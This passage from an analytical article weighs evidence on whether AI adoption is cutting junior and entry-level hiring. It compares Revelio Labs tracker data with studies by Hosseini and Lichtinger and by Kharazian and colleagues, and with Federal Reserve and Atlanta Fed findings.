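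Zweig never said whether companies had overhired. Low layoffs don't rule it out, because a company with too many staff can stop recruiting instead of laying people off, which would still hurt new graduates.

Zweig attributed low hiring and low turnover to a different problem, which does involve the use of AI. Job seekers can now apply automatically to huge numbers of jobs, and employers struggle to tell which applicants are suitable. He called this the one area where AI was harming the labor market, and said that if he ran a job board he would limit how many applications a person could submit each day. Daniel Chait, chief executive of the recruiting software company Greenhouse, said in Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot* (2025) that applications had risen 239% on average since ChatGPT's launch.

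Revelio measures the problem by counting postings per hire. It matches each posting to people who join the same company in the same state, role and seniority level within about six months. Employers now need more than five postings to make one hire, according to Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026). The ratio has been rising for six years, starting well before ChatGPT, and has risen faster since late 2022.

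Automated applications could explain the steepening but not the start. Employers may also be advertising more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill, and AI makes advertisements easier to write as well. Revelio Labs also cited complaints about recruiters who stop replying as a sign that the hiring process was getting worse, but by September these complaints were 1% below their October 2022 level.

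Even if Zweig is right about applications, they don't explain the 35% fall in job advertisements. Employers who find it harder to fill jobs have no clear reason to advertise fewer of them. Receiving many polished applications might still hurt beginners more than others, because beginners have little work history for employers to check.

Zweig also thought students were overreacting to AI. The hosts cited a 28% decline in computer science since 2022, which he called "a little premature" and attributed to fear of automation, though he admitted that this explanation was partly conjecture. He argued that anyone can easily use chatbots, but AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision, are harder to set up, so people with technical training may have an advantage. He wasn't very worried about a shortage of software engineers, since there are many already and better pay could persuade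 more of them to stay in the job.

Revelio's enrollment data, which come from student profiles, fit his account but don't isolate AI as the cause. Computer science enrollment peaked with students who started in 2022, the last class to enroll before ChatGPT. Tech companies also started cutting staff that year, and Learning News listed weaker tech hiring and a shrinking salary advantage alongside AI as reasons for the decline. Most of the students who chose something else in 2023 won't graduate until 2027, so their choices can't have affected the entry-level market of 2025.

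A little evidence suggests that the retreat is premature. Frank and colleagues used course syllabi to estimate how much of graduates' coursework overlapped with tasks AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found their first jobs slightly sooner. Their pay was also higher, but the difference was so small that it could easily be chance.

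## Do companies that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers?

If AI is already doing junior work, junior jobs should be disappearing fastest at the companies that use it. Comparing adopters with other companies can therefore test Zweig's expectations argument, but only imperfectly, because early adopters probably also expect the most from AI. A loss of junior jobs at those companies could reflect either replacement or expectations. Growth in junior jobs there would be more informative, since it is hard to reconcile with widespread replacement.

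Three studies have used Revelio's data to compare companies that adopted AI with other companies. One found a clear fall in junior employment, and two found some growth.

### Companies that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted AI. The two Harvard economists searched almost 200 million US postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" and found about 603,000 that matched. They then used a language model to pick out about 132,000 advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a company's work, such as an engineer who would set up a chatbot for the sales team. An advertisement for a marketer who knows ChatGPT wouldn't count. They classified a company as an adopter if it had posted at least one advertisement for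 an integrator.

The October 2025 version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper covers 284,974 companies, including 10,599 adopters. The May 2026 revision covers 281,111, including 10,433 adopters. Adopters make up less than 4% of the companies but about 16% of the jobs, because they average 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other companies.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at companies that adopted AI as at companies that didn't. Then it dropped at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

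The fall in junior employment came from less hiring. Compared with non-adopters, adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter from 2023 onward, and about one fewer left each quarter. That is a net loss of three a quarter, or 18 over six quarters. An average adopter has roughly 225 juniors, so the loss is about 8%, close to the main estimate.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in junior hiring as about 80%, which seems far too high. They divide the decline of four junior hires by 5.06, which appears to be the average for all companies. An average adopter makes about 30 hires a quarter, roughly 15 of them junior, so four fewer is a drop of about 27%.

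Adopters cluster in technology and professional services, so higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom might have hit them harder. The economists therefore compared juniors with seniors at the same company in the same quarter, which cancels out a company-wide hiring freeze. The gap was still about 9% when they also let juniors and seniors follow separate trends in each sector. They found no sign that junior jobs at adopters had been more sensitive to surprise interest rate changes before 2022 than those at other companies.

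They argue that a post-pandemic correction would have required an earlier surge in junior employment at adopters, and they don't see one. But there was a surge in the occupations highly exposed to AI. Between early 2018 and late 2022, adopters expanded junior employment in these occupations by about 15% relative to less exposed ones, beyond any such shift at non-adopters. By early 2025, they had lost about half of that gain. This looks a lot like a correction, except that senior employment in the same occupations had risen similarly and kept rising.

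The timing also doesn't fit automation well. In the main comparison, a company counts as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. Only about 30 companies a month were doing so before 2023, so perhaps 5% of the eventual adopters had advertised for one when junior employment began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what companies expected, and that they slowed junior hiring because this is cheaper than laying people off later, which is essentially Zweig's argument. They add that their data can't test this explanation, and that the decline may prove temporary if companies have overestimated AI.

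Another of their results is weak evidence against the idea that companies cut junior employment in anticipation of AI. Junior employment was flat for the two years before a company's first integrator posting, began falling about two quarters afterward, and was 8% lower after two years. Companies acting on expectations should have started cutting earlier. The evidence is weak because the posting date is only a rough guide to when a company began using AI.

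The method also misses companies whose staff use AI but that didn't hire anyone to install it. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives from late 2025, 78% of US firms were using AI (Atlanta Fed, 2026). So many of the "non-adopters" were probably using it too, which would make the estimated difference too small.

### Companies that pay for AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) measured AI adoption by spending. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments, and Simon is now Revelio's chief economist. They matched Ramp's records of payments to AI vendors with Revelio's headcounts for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

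"High-intensity" adopters were the third that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month. Over the two years after adoption, their total headcount was on average 10.2% higher than at the comparison firms, and their entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. The other adopters spent about $3 per employee and showed no clear change in either. The study defines entry-level by Revelio's seniority levels, so it doesn't estimate results for young people separately.

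Kharazian and colleagues compared firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later, because firms that never bought AI had already been growing more slowly. Suppose two software startups grow at the same pace until March 2024, when one starts paying for AI and the other waits until March 2025. Comparing their growth during that year shows how they diverge when only one has adopted AI.

This doesn't explain why one startup adopted earlier than another. For example, a startup may have raised money in March 2024 and used it to buy AI tools and hire ten people. About 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with under 10% of firms that never adopted, and the study controls only for sector. Kharazian told Human Resources Director that growth accelerates after adoption even among firms growing at similar rates, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*,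 but a funding round would produce the same acceleration.

The two groups also may not have been fully alike before adoption. In the preceding year, entry-level headcount at high-intensity firms differed significantly from the comparison group's in two of the 11 months tested, and total headcount differed in three. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such month on average for each measure.

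The gains are small in absolute terms. High-intensity adopters averaged only 27 employees, ten of them entry-level, so a 12% increase in entry-level staff is about one extra person. The other adopters averaged 193 employees, and there were more than twice as many of them, so about 95% of adopters' employees worked at firms where the study found no clear gain. The increase in total headcount was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media. These results give limited support to the paper's advice that young people choosing between similar employers should "choose the one that is using AI".

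### Revelio's AI Labor Market Tracker

Revelio launched its AI Labor Market Tracker in July 2026, with separate measures for exposure and adoption. The exposure measure uses an event study, which works roughly like this:

$$\log(P_{o,t}) = a_o + m_t + b_t E_o + \text{error}$$

*P* is the number of postings for occupation *o* in month *t*. The term *a* captures each occupation's usual number of postings, and *m* captures anything that affects all occupations equally in a given month. *E* is 1 for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0 for the least exposed fifth. Revelio sets *b* to zero in October 2022, so its value in a later month measures how much the gap between the two groups has changed since then.

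For example, postings for exposed jobs might fall from 100 to 54 while postings for other jobs fall from 200 to 180. Exposed jobs have kept 54% of their postings and the others 90%, so the gap is 40% (0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60). Exposed jobs had fewer postings to begin with, but that doesn't affect the gap, unlike in Simon's 2025 regression.

The gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is much smaller in employment than in job postings, where it was mostly at junior levels. According to Revelio Labs, employment has grown about 4% less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed since ChatGPT's launch, with a larger gap among younger workers. A smaller gap in employment is expected because headcount includes workers hired in earlier years.

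Revelio Labs identified adopters by their integrator postings, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did, but got a more positive result. From October 2022, adopters' headcount grew 27% relative to non-adopters, with senior headcount growing 31% and junior headcount 6%. If non-adopters' headcount had stayed the same, an adopter with 40 juniors and 60 seniors would have ended up with about 42 juniors and 79 seniors, and the junior share of its staff would have fallen from 40% to 35%.

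Revelio acknowledges that adopters were already growing faster, and its comparison adjusts only for the month. Some of the 27% would presumably have happened without AI.

The tracker's numbers also change between editions. Revelio Labs first reported that complaints about recruiters who stop replying had risen about 9% since October 2022, but its September edition puts the July figure at 3%. That edition also reports that the monthly number of companies adopting AI was 17% lower than in July.

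### Why the results differ

| Study | How it identifies adopters | Comparison group | Junior headcount | Senior headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Integrator postings to March 2025 | Non-adopters | −9% after six quarters | Continued its faster growth |
| Kharazian and colleagues | AI spending to February 2026 | Later adopters | +12% at high-intensity firms, no clear change at others | +8% at high-intensity firms, no clear change at others |
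| Revelio Labs | Integrator postings, July 2026 edition | Non-adopters | +6% | +31% |

The sharpest conflict is between the 9% fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found and the tracker's 6% rise, because both use Revelio's data, integrator postings and the same two junior levels. Controls don't obviously explain the difference, since a comparison that adjusts for little beyond the date also gives the 9% fall. The economists' decision to leave out about 800 of the largest companies doesn't obviously explain it either, because their main results held when they included those companies.

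The tracker covers more than a year of additional data, so juniors at adopters may have recovered. But going from 9% below non-adopters in mid-2024 to 6% above them in mid-2026 would require a relative gain of about 16% in two years, which seems too large for a recovery alone.

A change in which companies count as adopters may explain more. A company has to be recruiting to advertise for an integrator, so those that joined the group in 2025 and 2026 were probably doing better than average. If Revelio treats them as adopters for the whole period, as Hosseini and Lichtinger do in their main comparison, their earlier growth counts toward the adopters' total. Hosseini and Lichtinger would have counted some of these companies as non-adopters. Comparing the two sets of adopters over the same months would show how much this matters.

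The two studies' results are closer than they seem when juniors are compared with seniors. In the tracker, the ratio of junior to senior headcount at adopters has fallen about 19% relative to non-adopters (1.06 / 1.31 = 0.81). Hosseini and Lichtinger's equivalent figure was about 9% after six quarters. Part of the tracker's gap probably reflects faster senior growth that began long before ChatGPT.

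Revelio calls the tracker's results "broadly similar" to those of the Ramp study. That is fair for total headcount but not for juniors, whose share of employment rose by 1.1 percentage points at Ramp's high-intensity adopters and fell by 0.5 points at the low-intensity adopters. The low-intensity adopters are much larger and closer in size to the companies that advertise for integrators. Small, fast-growing startups may be adding juniors while bigger companies shift toward experienced staff.

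### Is adoption displacing young workers?

In the interview with Sowash, Zweig said he was optimistic that technology wouldn't cause widespread displacement or large spikes in unemployment. Since he saw AI doing harm only in job applications, he presumably didn't think adoption was displacing young workers. His company's tracker data on total employment at companies that adopt AI support his view, but the data on junior workers are much less reassuring.

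Some of the best evidence for Zweig's view comes from Denmark. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found employment patterns by age similar to those in the Stanford payroll study, but employment changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. We would expect this result if Zweig's explanation were right, but also if AI weren't the cause at all.

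Adopters could also grow by taking business from their rivals. Imagine two accounting firms with 100 juniors each. One adopts AI, wins some of the other's clients and grows to 102 juniors, while its rival shrinks to 96. The adopter's junior headcount has grown about 6% relative to its rival's, as in the tracker, but the two firms together employ two fewer juniors. A study comparing them would count the rival's losses as a gain for the adopter. Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimate has the reverse problem, since juniors whom adopters didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

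Totals for whole industries avoid this problem, because they include both the adopters and most of their rivals. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note, Liu and Webber (2026) found no reduction in postings in industries or firms with higher AI adoption. This makes large hidden losses at rivals less likely. But they didn't separate junior postings from senior ones, so a rise in senior postings could have offset a fall in junior ones. Their firm-level result also conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that total postings fell at adopters from early 2023.

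Zweig's alternative explanation is that expectations about AI are driving the decline, but the average executive doesn't seem to expect a large enough effect to explain it. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, executives said AI had made little difference to employment so far and expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years. At Revelio's US hiring rate, a company makes about 21 hires a year for every 100 employees, or 63 over three years. Cutting 1.2 of those would reduce hiring by about 2%, far less than the 35% fall in entry-level postings. Expectations could still matter a great deal if they are much stronger at the companies that hire graduates.

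The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Zweig's. Companies that adopt AI are generally not shrinking, and some are hiring more juniors. It is still unclear whether larger adopters employ fewer juniors than they would without AI, but the most detailed study suggests they do.

### Change within occupations

Zweig told Sowash that displacement depends most on how quickly the tasks within a job can change. A paralegal who used to draft letters might now check letters that AI has drafted, without changing job title or employer.

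Revelio measures change in work activities as the share of the economy's activity mix that would have to shift to match the mix a year earlier. If drafting fell from 60% of the work to 50% and checking rose from 40% to 50%, the measure would be 10%. According to Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026), it has historically been about 4% but recently rose to 8%, with 94% of the change occurring within occupations. The September edition of the tracker puts the within-occupation share at 90% and restates July's as 89%.

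The large share within occupations may be weak evidence about AI, since the mix of occupations changes little in any year. The doubling is more interesting, but Revelio infers activities from profiles and job advertisements. If people increasingly use AI to write these, the descriptions could change faster than the work. Ahn and Carollo (2026) provide some independent support from official US surveys. Since large language models arrived, workers with high AI exposure and adoption have changed activities within their jobs noticeably more than others. Their rates of finding and switching jobs have also fallen more.

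Change within occupations can still hurt beginners if the tasks that disappear are the ones they used to do. In postings from about 1,000 companies, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters had dropped AI-exposed tasks from junior postings more than non-adopters had, even within the same occupation. The estimate for juniors was only marginally significant, but senior postings showed no similar pattern. They also found no sign that senior tasks had moved into junior jobs, which might have made up for the loss.
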